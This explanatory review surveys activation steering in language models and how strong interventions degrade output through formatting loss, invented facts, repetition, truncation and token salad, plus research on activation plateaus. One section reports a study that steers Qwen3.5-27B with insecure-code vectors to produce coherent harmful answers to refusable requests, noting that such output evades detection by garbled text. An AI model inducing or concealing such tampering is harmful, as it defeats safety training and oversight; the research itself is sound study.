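# How off-distribution activation states degrade language model behavior

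## Activations, interventions and what off-distribution means

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. In the process it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which anyone running the model on their own machine can change partway through. Activation steering means changing them to influence what the model writes. Small changes shift the topic or tone, but large ones make the model repeat itself, stop early or write nonsense.

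In an early example, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*) gave OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL the opening "I went up to my friend and said". The unaltered model continued with a quarrel about whether the friend could help. They built a vector from the sentences "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly" and added a multiple of it to the activations before layer 20. With a multiplier of 4, the speaker started talking about an episode of something called *Wedding Season*. With a multiplier of 100, the output contained "I don't know what i n the being of it".

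At still larger steering multipliers, a model can end up repeating one word. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) steered eleven models toward concepts such as joy. At a multiplier of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". They also proved that as the multiplier grows without limit, the next-token probabilities stop depending on the prompt, so a program that always picks the most likely token would repeat the same one forever.

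### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Take the token "dogs" in "I love dogs". A lookup table turns it into a vector, its embedding, which in GPT-2-XL has 1,600 numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so whatever is already there stays unless a later layer happens to add its opposite. With h for the stream, one layer does this:

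a = Attention(Norm(h))
h′ = h + a
h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Norm is a normalisation step such as LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm divides by their root mean square. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned constant. Making a vector a hundred times longer therefore barely changes the input to attention and the MLP, although the residual stream keeps the full length.

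Tokens exchange information only through attention. Each attention head computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each token's normalised activation. It scores the current token's query against the key of every token up to and including the current one, s = q·k/√d, where d is the number of coordinates in a key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The head's output is the weighted average of the values. The exponential makes the weights sensitive to differences in score, so a token that scores 5 higher than another gets about 148 times the weight. Because the weights always sum to one, some tokens must receive weight even when none holds useful information for the head. Much of that weight often goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. The MLP, a small neural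 network, then processes each token separately.

After the last layer, the model normalises the activation and multiplies it by a matrix to produce logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a sampling step picks either the most likely token or a random one according to those probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs it through the same layers.

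The program stores the keys and values of earlier tokens at each layer in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Suppose a researcher changes the activation of "dogs" just before layer 20. The cache then holds the original keys and values for "dogs" below layer 20 and altered ones from layer 20 upward. Every later token attends to this mixture, even if the researcher changes nothing else. The damage can also spread through the text, because an odd token, once sampled, enters the first layer as ordinary input.

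### Interventions, steering vectors and features

An activation intervention replaces the activation h of some tokens at some layer with another vector, then lets the rest of the computation run as usual with the model's weights unchanged. The most common kind, additive steering, replaces h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Clamping and rotation choose the replacement differently and are described later.

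The usual v is a difference of means. Taimeskhanov and colleagues reason about it with a nine-letter alphabet in which lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters stand for three concepts. Suppose the aim is to steer toward lowercase, and pretend that an activation has just two coordinates, with these invented values:

| Lowercase text | Activation | Uppercase text | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| aab | (3, 4) | ABB | (0, 4) |
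| bba | (5, 4) | AAB | (2, 4) |
| acc | (3, 6) | CAC | (0, 6) |
| cca | (5, 6) | CBA | (2, 6) |
| Mean | (4, 5) | Mean | (1, 5) |

Subtracting the means gives v = (3, 0). The second coordinate, which varies for reasons unrelated to case, cancels out. Adding v once to the activation of ABB moves it from (0, 4) to (3, 4), which is the activation of aab. Adding it ten times gives (30, 4), which is far from the activations of all eight texts.

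In a real model the examples are longer but the arithmetic is the same. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used pairs of prompts that share a multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter. They took the difference between each pair's activations at that letter, averaged the differences over many pairs, and added the result at every token after the user's prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead had a model write 500 responses that show a trait, and averaged the activations over all the tokens in those responses.

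The multiplier α means little without the length of v. A better measure is relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the length (the norm) of the activation it joins. For ABB, whose norm is 4, that is 0.75 at α = 1 and 7.5 at α = 10. Turner and colleagues got readable text from GPT-2-XL with multipliers of 10 and 15. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), under 20% of outputs from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were degenerate at multipliers between −2.5 and 2.5, and the model failed completely from 20 upward. Some of that gap is only a difference of units, though some may be a real difference between the models.

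A steering vector can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few recurring directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The encoder computes an amount fᵢ for each feature i, by a linear map that sets negative results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation x:

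x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector and dᵢ is the direction for feature i. Training penalises both the error of the rebuilt vector and the total amount of feature activity, so most amounts end up at zero. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. The SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the list of features for a natural activation may miss up to about a third of its content.

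### Three senses of off-distribution

Natural activations are the ones the unmodified model produces on ordinary text. Papers on steering often attribute broken output to activations unlike these. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, blame "out-of-distribution hidden states" for the gibberish they saw at high steering strength. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) suggests that adding a constant to a feature may produce states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. Both remarks are explanations rather than measurements, and they may not mean the same thing. "Off-distribution" has at least three senses.

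An activation is **unreachable** if no prompt makes the unmodified model produce it. Prompts consist of whole tokens, while α can take any value, so an edit is unlikely to land exactly on a state that some prompt produces (a later section covers a proof). For example, Turner and colleagues point out that a steering vector can add three times "wedding" and subtract three times a blank space on top of the word "I", which no sequence of tokens can do.

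An activation is **rare** if natural activations seldom fall near it. Rarity is a matter of degree and depends on how we measure distance. Natural activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a shift of ten units may be common in one direction but never seen in another.

An activation is off-distribution in the **disruptive** sense if the later layers respond to it in a way they do not respond to natural activations. For instance, attention may go to the wrong tokens, or the MLPs may produce unusually large outputs. The only way to test for this is to run the network.

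An activation can easily be unreachable, rare or disruptive without being all three. An edit with α = 0.001 almost certainly produces an unreachable activation, but not a rare or disruptive one. A prompt of random keystrokes may produce rare activations, which are reachable by definition because a prompt produced them. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times the highest value they had recorded for it, which is about as rare as a feature value can be. The model still replied in sentences, though it oddly claimed to be the bridge.

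Steering can also do damage without producing an off-distribution state. In the toy example, one dose of v gives ABB the activation of aab, which is natural but wrong for the text. Real steering vectors also cause unintended changes along features other than the target, which *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls collateral damage. The paper traces this damage to an assumption implicit in plain addition, that a push of a given size does equal harm in every direction. If a steered model does worse at arithmetic, the cause might be an off-distribution activation or an ordinary one with the wrong content, and lower test scores alone cannot show which.

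Even an unusual prompt produces activations that are consistent across layers, because they all come from one computation on the same tokens. Editing the activations that enter layer 20 breaks this consistency, because the cached keys and values from earlier layers still come from the original text. Even so, a mild edit can disturb a model less than an out-of-place word. Turner and colleagues scored GPT-2-XL on sentences from the web, once with a weddings vector added to its activations and once with the word "weddings" placed in front of the text. On sentences about weddings, both changes improved prediction by about the same amount. On unrelated sentences, the extra word raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 13%, while the vector left it almost unchanged.

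Hao and colleagues also use "out-of-distribution" for prompts unlike those used to build the steering vector. They found that steering made no obvious difference on such prompts, a result about how well the vector carries over to new questions. From here on, "off-distribution" refers only to activations.

### How researchers measure the damage

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of one quarter has a cross-entropy of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

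Researchers use these numbers in two ways. Some run the steered model on text that people wrote and measure how much worse its predictions get, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did with a million tokens from the web. Others use an unsteered model to score the text that the steered model wrote. Turner and colleagues used OpenAI's davinci-002 to score text from Llama 3, and found that steering Llama 3 to continue negative film reviews in a positive vein raised the text's perplexity from about 6 to 15. The second method can miss repetition. After a phrase has appeared ten times, the eleventh is easy to predict, so perplexity can fall while the text gets worse.

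Judged coherence avoids that problem by having a person or a strong model rate the output, though the rating's accuracy depends on the judge. Hao and colleagues had Llama 3 70B give each answer one score for grammar and sense and another for how strongly it showed the target behavior, then multiplied the two scores.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions the steered model gets right. The most common test is MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so a model that would become incoherent by its third sentence may still score well. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) relies mainly on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems where the model writes out its working. It also counts how many long reasoning texts fail to finish, meaning that they have not ended after 2,048 tokens, repeat a run of tokens back to back,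 or are more than half repetition by the paper's measure.

A detector's AUROC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case (say, a tampered activation) than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If tampering is very rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms.

### Early reports

Steering by simple vector addition became popular in 2023 with Activation Addition, which needed only one pair of prompts. Turner and colleagues, who developed the method, listed the wedding vector at strength 100 among its failures. In December 2023, Panickssery and colleagues introduced Contrastive Activation Addition and applied it to seven behaviors in Llama 2 chat models. They found that larger multipliers degraded open-ended text, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, and restricted their experiments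 to a narrower range. Anthropic introduced the technique to the public in May 2024 by putting a steered Claude online for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when users asked how to spend ten dollars, the model told them to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. In October 2024, Anthropic published a more systematic test of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet at strengths from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range, at worst leaving the model unusable. To the researchers' surprise, the range was the same for all 29 features.

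## What degradation looks like as an intervention gets stronger

As researchers increase the steering strength, a model usually loses accuracy first. Its text then becomes stilted or drifts off topic, and later becomes repetitive. At the highest strengths, the model stops early or produces token salad, a jumble of unrelated words and symbols. This order is only rough, and some steering vectors skip stages. The strength at which each symptom appears varies a lot between models, vectors and layers.

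### The symptoms in rough order

Accuracy can fall because the model stops putting its answers in the required form. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, gave Qwen 3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, 200 easy science questions and steered it from English toward Chinese. Accuracy was 92% without steering and 80.5% with moderate steering. But only 174 of the steered responses contained a valid final answer, and 92.5% of those were right, so most of the lost accuracy came from formatting. Asking the unsteered model to use Chinese also lowered accuracy, to 85.5%, which suggests that part of the loss comes from the change of language rather than from the altered activations. Under strong steering, every response contained Chinese and none contained a valid answer.

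Fluent text with wrong content tends to come next. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, had 13 models summarize chats, news stories and scientific papers at steering strengths from −5 to 5. Quality dropped substantially beyond 2 in either direction. The models first invented facts that suited the steering. When the vector favored positive sentiment, for example, they added happy events that were not in the article. Steering for reading level caused fewer inventions, perhaps because a writer can simplify a sentence without changing its facts. At higher strengths, the summaries turned into strings of words associated with the steering vector.

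Toxicity was the worst case. In Llama 8B, summaries got much worse at strengths above 1, yet toxic language hardly appeared below 2. When it did appear, it was often a loop of toxic keywords. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training that opposes the behavior. They also tried not steering tokens whose activations already lay further along the vector than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but weakened control, so at least some of the damage came from steering tokens that didn't need it.

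*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a made-up restaurant review as an example of token salad: "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". The review still contains words about restaurants, and a program that counts positive words would give it some credit, so a score for the target behavior can keep rising while the text becomes incoherent.

### Repetition collapse and truncation collapse

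*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* examines the later symptoms in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using Contrastive Activation Addition to steer seven behaviors related to alignment. It sorts the failures into repetition collapse and truncation collapse and sets a quantitative criterion for each. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) uses similar categories in its instructions to a language model that judges steered agents. It defines repetition as the same sentence or phrase appearing three or more times, almost word for word, and truncation as output that breaks off mid-sentence, with the agent never completing a sentence afterwards. The judge must ignore contradictions and general incoherence, so an agent could produce meaningless strings of tokens or invented facts and still have a low collapse rate.

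In the Llama study, collapse set in abruptly under certain conditions instead of building up gradually. Some behaviors and steering directions were more vulnerable than others. For example, adding a vector might cause collapse where subtracting it did not. Adding and subtracting the same vector move an activation equally far, so the length of the steering vector can't fully explain the collapse. Distance from natural activations still might, because an activation can be closer to the edge of the natural range in one direction than in the other.

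Srivastav found a similar asymmetry in language steering. He counted an output as a success if it scored at least 0.8 for the target language and its repetition rate was below 0.5. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of outputs succeeded when he steered from Chinese toward English, but only 6.6% did in the opposite direction. English was the easier target in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included it, while steering between Chinese and Spanish showed no consistent asymmetry. These success rates don't separate outputs that failed because they were repetitive from those that failed because they stayed in the original language. Random vectors of the same length also moved some of the larger Qwen models toward English, so these models may default to English when their activations are disturbed.

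The same Llama study reduced collapse, and kept the steering effective, by steering only early tokens. One plausible reason is that the first words set the behavior and later tokens continue it from the text, so further pushes add mostly damage. The choice of tokens also changes how much strength a model can take. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the highest multipliers it used before the text became corrupted:

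| Steered tokens | Gemma | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |

Steering every output token had the same limit as steering a single prompt token, but steering the whole prompt lowered the limit at least tenfold. This may be because every output token attends to the whole prompt, but the multipliers alone aren't enough to confirm this.

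### Dose and response in Qwen3.5-27B

The most detailed figures come from *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a study of how steering can make a model harmful. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated requests too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B this way, ran 6,000 coding requests through the copy and the original, and averaged the differences in activations to get one steering vector per layer. They then added these vectors to layers 0–15 of the original model's 64 layers and gave it 313 requests that a safe model should refuse. A judge model scored each response for coherence from 0 to 100, and scores above 50 passed.

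| Steering strength | Coherent responses | Coherent and harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 (100%) | 1 (0.32%) |
| 2 | at least 27 | 27 (8.63%) |
| 2.5 | at least 117 | 117 (37.38%) |
| 3 | 63 (20.13%) | 40 (12.78%) |
| 5 | 4 (1.28%) | 0 (0%) |

The minimums at strengths 2 and 2.5 follow from the last column, which counts only coherent responses. The average coherence score was 94 at strength 1, 26 at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5.

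Harmful answers peaked at strength 2.5, then fell as more of the output became incoherent. On one request, the output at strength 3 opened with the same formatting tag four times in a row, and at strength 5 it opened with a line-break tag followed by end-of-text markers. A benchmark that counts only harmful answers would score this output the same as a refusal. But 40 of the 63 answers that were still coherent at strength 3 were harmful, so the vector was still having its intended effect when the model could write coherently. The 117 harmful answers at strength 2.5 are a bigger concern for anyone who hopes to detect tampering by looking for garbled text, as a later section discusses.

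The same nominal strength had different effects in different layers. At strength 3, the share of coherent harmful answers in layers 22–25 was 23.32% in one experiment and 33.55% in another, compared with 12.78% in layers 0–15. This may be partly because the residual stream carries every addition forward, so steering sixteen layers adds up to a larger push than steering four.

The direction of the added vectors probably matters as well. Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure with a copy trained on secure code and added the resulting vectors to layers 22–25 at strength 3. All 313 responses were coherent and none was harmful. But they did not scale the two sets of vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vectors may have had a milder effect only because they were shorter.

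### How the damage varies by layer

Srivastav varied the layer and strength of steering together to find where in the network it does the most damage. For each layer, he found a direction that separates two languages and defined a strength of 1 as the average gap between them along that direction. He tried strengths up to 30 in models with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters and mapped how often word sequences recurred in the output.

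The maps cover every layer in 20 combinations of model and steering direction. In all 20, strongly steering the late layers made the output fail in some way, typically starting about three quarters of the way through the network. The final layer was clearly the worst in only 12. In 19, the entropy of the output, a measure of how varied its tokens are, also fell toward the end of the network.

Some results did not fit the general pattern. Llama 3.1 8B was already unstable in its middle layers. When Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5-2B from Chinese to English in its late layers, the output became repetitive and the token probabilities concentrated on a few tokens. Steering from English to Chinese could make the output just as repetitive without concentrating the probabilities in the same way.

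Late layers may be fragile because few layers remain to correct the push. But some late layers may also have received larger pushes, because the maps compare layers at the same multiplier, and the relative strength of a given multiplier varies by layer. Each output was at most 40 tokens long, which is enough to detect a model that starts looping at once, but not one that loops or stops early after several paragraphs.

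### Do larger models break before they yield?

Steering is useful only at strengths high enough to produce the target behavior but low enough to keep the text coherent. If the strength needed to produce the behavior rises more with model size than the strength at which the text breaks down, this range will shrink as models grow and eventually disappear.

Braun and colleagues found the opposite across models from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The larger ones were easier to control and stayed coherent at intervention strengths that badly damaged the smaller ones. They suggest that the extra layers absorb the disturbance, though they did not test this.

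The evidence that the window of usable steering strengths narrows as models get larger comes largely from a forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*. It describes a small experiment in which Claude tried to steer Google's Gemma 3 models into calling the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in otherwise identical sentences. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The window also narrowed with size on two more questions, which were tried only on the three smaller models.

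This evidence is weak because the experiment used three questions and the simplest kind of steering vector, and measured lost ability with five short programming tasks. The author suspects that a specific false fact is unusually hard to steer toward, since larger models may store the true one redundantly across many layers. The author also acknowledges that a lack of skill at steering may have contributed. One commenter suggested that natural activations in larger models form a more complex shape, so steering in a straight line moves activations outside it sooner. Another recommended steering more layers and asking more varied questions.

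Cao and colleagues' results don't show larger models degrading first either. At strength 3, the share of coherent harmful answers was 18.21% in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, 19.81% in the 9-billion one and 23.32% in the 27-billion one. On a second set of requests, it was 27.00%, 39.67% and 35.33%. The number of steered layers also differed between the models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Trends within one model family may not hold in others. *Steering off Course* tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that their effectiveness varied widely, with no benefit in many models.

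Larger models probably tolerate stronger steering. Whether a model becomes incoherent before it shows the intended behavior seems to depend more on the behavior than on the model's size. Toxicity was hard to induce coherently in every model that Braun and colleagues steered, regardless of size, while topic and sentiment were easy to change.

### Separating preference from utility

Strong steering changes which answer a model favors and also how likely it is to give a proper answer at all. Xu and colleagues measure the two separately. Take a prompt with two well-formed answers, such as a glowing restaurant review A₊ and a scathing one A₋. Let L₊ and L₋ be their cross-entropy losses, so that P(A₊) = e^(−L₊) and P(A₋) = e^(−L₋). Xu and colleagues assume that each probability is the product of u, the chance that the model does the task properly, and a preference for one kind of answer:

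P(A₊) = u · p₊
P(A₋) = u · p₋
p₊ + p₋ = 1

Dividing the first line by the second cancels u, which leaves the preference log-odds:

log(p₊ / p₋) = log(P(A₊) / P(A₋)) = L₋ − L₊

Adding the two lines gives u = P(A₊) + P(A₋), because the preferences sum to one. The utility log-odds are therefore:

log(u / (1 − u)) = log[(e^(−L₊) + e^(−L₋)) / (1 − e^(−L₊) − e^(−L₋))]

Suppose the glowing review has a probability of 0.03 and the scathing one 0.01. The preference log-odds are log 3, about 1.1, and the utility log-odds are log(0.04/0.96), about −3.2. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, the preference log-odds rise to 2.2 and the utility log-odds fall to −4.6. The glowing review is now nine times as likely as the scathing one, up from three times, but the model is less likely to write either.

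The weak point is defining utility u as the sum of the probabilities of two reference answers, which is only a rough proxy for coherence. A steered model might write a third review that is just as good, and its utility would still fall.

Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as they varied the strength of the intervention. Preference changed in proportion to the strength at first, then its curve bent and finally levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions before levelling off. Slight steering sometimes raised utility a little above its unsteered value. The curves had much the same shape when the researchers changed the models' weights instead of their activations.

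To explain them, Xu and colleagues assume that natural activations lie near a manifold, and that the later layers handle an activation less reliably the further it is from there. They call this reliability validity, and let it decay with the steering strength α:

D(α) = (1 + (α − c)² / s)^(−r)

Here c is the strength at which the steered activation supposedly meets the manifold, s sets how wide the safe range is, and r sets how fast validity falls outside it. Positive and negative strengths each have their own c, s and r. The two log-odds are then:

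preference = (kα + β) · D(α) + b
utility = β′ · D′(α) + b′

k measures how well the steering vector lines up with the preference, and D′ has the same form as D but its own parameters. While D is close to 1, preference changes linearly with α. Further out, D shrinks. If r is above one half, D shrinks faster than α grows, so the preference curve bends and settles toward b. Utility has no kα term because, in this model, the steering vector has almost no direct effect on it and decay is the only cause of damage.

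These formulas fit the measurements well, with R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) above 0.95 in most cases. But Xu and colleagues assume the manifold and fit curves to the log-odds, without measuring how far a steered activation is from it. The utility formula has eight adjustable numbers and the preference formula nine, so a good fit to smooth curves is not very surprising. Any other cause of damage that grows smoothly with strength could produce the same shapes.

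The analysis also led to a training method for steering vectors called SPLIT, which minimises:

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ · max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The last term penalises the vector until the preference log-odds reach a chosen margin θ. On a test that combines scores for concept, instruction-following and fluency, with a maximum of 2, SPLIT vectors scored 1.65 in both Gemma and Qwen. Difference-of-means vectors scored 1.06 in Gemma and 1.00 in Qwen. The best rival training method scored 1.56 and 1.64, so most of the gain over difference-of-means came from training the vector, which both methods do.

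The output can also collapse onto a few words when no manifold is involved. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model that turns each prompt into one vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, so there are no later layers for steering to disturb. They prove that as the steering strength rises, the probability of most tokens climbs to a peak and then falls. Suppose the logits of "joy", "happy" and "table" are 0, 2 and 4, and each unit of steering adds 3, 2 and 0. The probability of "happy" is 12% without steering, 47% at a strength of 2 and 5% at a strength of 5, where "joy" has 95%. Tokens unrelated to the target peak earlier than target tokens, which leaves a range of strengths where the target is likely and the choice of words is still varied. The peaks occur at different strengths for different prompts, so no single strength suits every prompt.

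Some of the collapse in real models may therefore come from the softmax alone, and not from activations that the later layers can't handle. This would explain a loop of toxic keywords under toxicity steering well. It fits less well with the formatting tags that Qwen3.5-27B repeated, unless the insecure-code vector also favored those tokens.

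## Why models tolerate small departures from natural activations

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation a prompt could produce. The proof covers weak steering as well as steering strong enough to ruin the output, yet models write normally under weak steering. Therefore, the fact that no prompt can produce an activation isn't enough to explain degraded output. The later layers must be able to handle some departures from natural activations but not others.

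### Why no prompt matches a steered activation

A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so we could number all prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and likewise the activations they produce. The space around these activations is far larger, because each coordinate can take any real value. Adding a randomly chosen real vector to one of these activations therefore has zero chance of giving another, just as adding a randomly chosen real number to a fraction has zero chance of giving another fraction.

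A steering vector isn't random, though. It comes from the model's own activations and might land exactly on another prompt's activation, as it did in the nine-letter example. To rule this out for transformers, Mishra and colleagues treat the model's weights Θ as the random quantity. For two different prompts s and s′, they define

g(Θ) = ‖F(s′; Θ) − F(s; Θ) − v(Θ)‖²

Here F is the activation at a chosen layer and token, and v is the difference-of-means vector. g is zero only if steering s gives exactly the activation of s′. The argument then runs as follows:

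1. F is real-analytic in the weights, which means that near any point it equals its Taylor series. Sums, averages and squares keep this property, so g has it too.
2. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume.
3. It is therefore enough to find one set of weights with g above zero. The paper builds one by hand, with most weights at zero so that the network does little more than pass its embeddings through.
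4. Random initial weights then give a collision with probability zero. An earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues, that a finite number of training steps preserves such properties, extends this to trained models.
5. The pairs of prompts also form a numbered list, so their zero probabilities still add up to zero.

Another theorem in the paper shows that even if someone chooses a vector that forces a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next token.

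The proof assumes smooth MLP functions, such as GELU, and exact real numbers. Actual models store each coordinate in a limited number of bits, so exact matches are possible in principle. The proof also requires that the prompts used to build the vector vary in length and that no position hold the same token in all of them. Chat prompts usually open with the same marker, which breaks the second requirement as written, although Mishra and colleagues consider it met by all practical prompt sets. A different hand-built example might avoid this problem, and the counting argument makes the conclusion plausible anyway.

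They also searched for matching prompts in three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Their search algorithm, SipIt, tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations. When the researchers steered the activations toward an evil persona or away from refusal, SipIt found no match even for the first token, in any model or prompt. When they made it accept the nearest token each time, it mostly rebuilt the original prompt, so the steered activations were generally still closest to the prompt they came from. SipIt only considers prompts of the same length as the original, so this search leaves out most prompts.

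In Llama and Gemma, a persona vector multiplier of 1 gave readable text in the evil persona, while a multiplier of 2 gave what the paper calls "garbage". Both multipliers produce unreachable activations, so knowing that an activation is unreachable is little help in predicting whether the text will be readable.

### Plateaus around natural activations

Experiments that move an activation gradually and track the output offer a better explanation. Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report* (2024) described activation plateaus in GPT-2, areas around natural activations where small changes have little effect. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found similar areas in larger models in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*.

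Janiak and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". The most likely next tokens are "quiet" and "a", respectively. Let A and B be the activations of the last word after the first layer. They replaced A with A + t(B − A), raised t from 0 to 1 in small steps, and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved from its original value. In Qwen2-0.5B, this final activation hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. For pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance grew almost linearly with t.

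The researchers concluded that similar prompts share a stable region and dissimilar ones lie in separate regions. The straight lines are weaker evidence than the jumps. Each curve is scaled by its own final distance, so a straight line shows that the change was steady but not that it was small.

The regions develop during training. In models with random weights, the output changed almost linearly as activations were interpolated between the prompts in 1,000 unrelated pairs. The jumps grew steeper as training went on, and they were steeper in larger models, up to the 7 billion parameters tested. Steeper boundaries don't imply wider plateaus, so they don't explain why larger models stayed coherent at higher steering strengths in Braun and colleagues' experiments.

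*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how wide a plateau is. When one natural activation was moved toward another, the steepest change usually came 30% to 70% of the way there. On average it came after a push of about 21 units, a relative strength of roughly 0.37, given that a typical activation in that layer has a norm of about 56. Plateaus were flatter around natural activations than around artificial ones assembled from SAE features.

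The same study warns against measuring plateaus by KL divergence, which compares two sets of next-token probabilities. KL divergence stayed flat and then jumped even when the researchers changed the activation just before the logits, where no later layer could have corrected the change. Plateaus in the activations themselves are better evidence of correction.

### What flattens the plateau

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the effect through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary a little sharper. When the researchers held the MLPs' outputs constant during the interpolation, the plateaus disappeared, while holding attention's outputs constant made little difference. At the boundary, the MLPs became much more sensitive to small changes in their input. A version of the model without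 LayerNorm had almost the same plateaus, although it was fine-tuned from a model with LayerNorm and might have learned a substitute.

The plateaus were flatter when more layers lay between the edit and the measurement. This supports the idea that Srivastav's models were fragile to late steering because few layers remained to correct it. But the interpolation changed activations at only one token, whereas steering often changes them at every token, so the correction may be less effective against steering.

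*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of correction. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to partly undo what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between the two layers' additions averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's addition, the opposing part of the next layer's addition changed roughly in proportion. The pattern was absent early in training and emerged during pretraining.

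Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this opposition between layers is why effective steering needs such strong amplification. It probably does not create plateaus, because the two exceptions, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, both have them. The experiments also concern vectors produced by the previous layer, and the next layer may not counteract a steering vector added from outside in the same way.

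### Error correction that favors features

A common theory is that training produces this correction because models represent more features than an activation has coordinates, which researchers call superposition. The feature directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature also shows up weakly along many others. To compute reliably, the network has to suppress this interference while letting real features through. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a push along a single feature leaves the plateau sooner than a push along a mixture of two, as the theory predicts.

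They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B toward a chosen direction without changing the norm, and recorded the angle at which the activation near the end of the network had changed by a set amount. Suppose a push contains two directions. Let a be the amount of the first, as a fraction of the amount that would end the plateau on its own, and let b be the same for the second. The boundary of the plateau fitted this curve:

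aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

If p is 2, only the total size of the push matters (after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each direction), whether or not the push lies along a single feature. If p is above 2, a mixture of two directions needs a larger push than either direction alone. The median p was 2.30 for difference-of-means directions such as wealth and gender, 2.19 for SAE features, and 2.02 for random directions and for averaged differences between unrelated prompts. The result for difference-of-means directions held in five other models.

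The effect is small. According to the formula with p = 2.3, an even mixture (a = b) has to be only about 5% longer than a pure push to leave the plateau. The true effect may be larger, because these directions only approximate the model's features. In a small network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell toward 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the features.

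If this account is right, models have unusual difficulty correcting for steering vectors, because these are meant to point along features. Rotating activations toward wealth and gender directions did change later activations more than rotating them by the same angle in random directions. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus could have another cause, such as layers moving activations back onto an activation manifold. In preliminary searches, they also found directions with a high p that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high p is not enough to identify a feature.

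### Basins and the barriers between them

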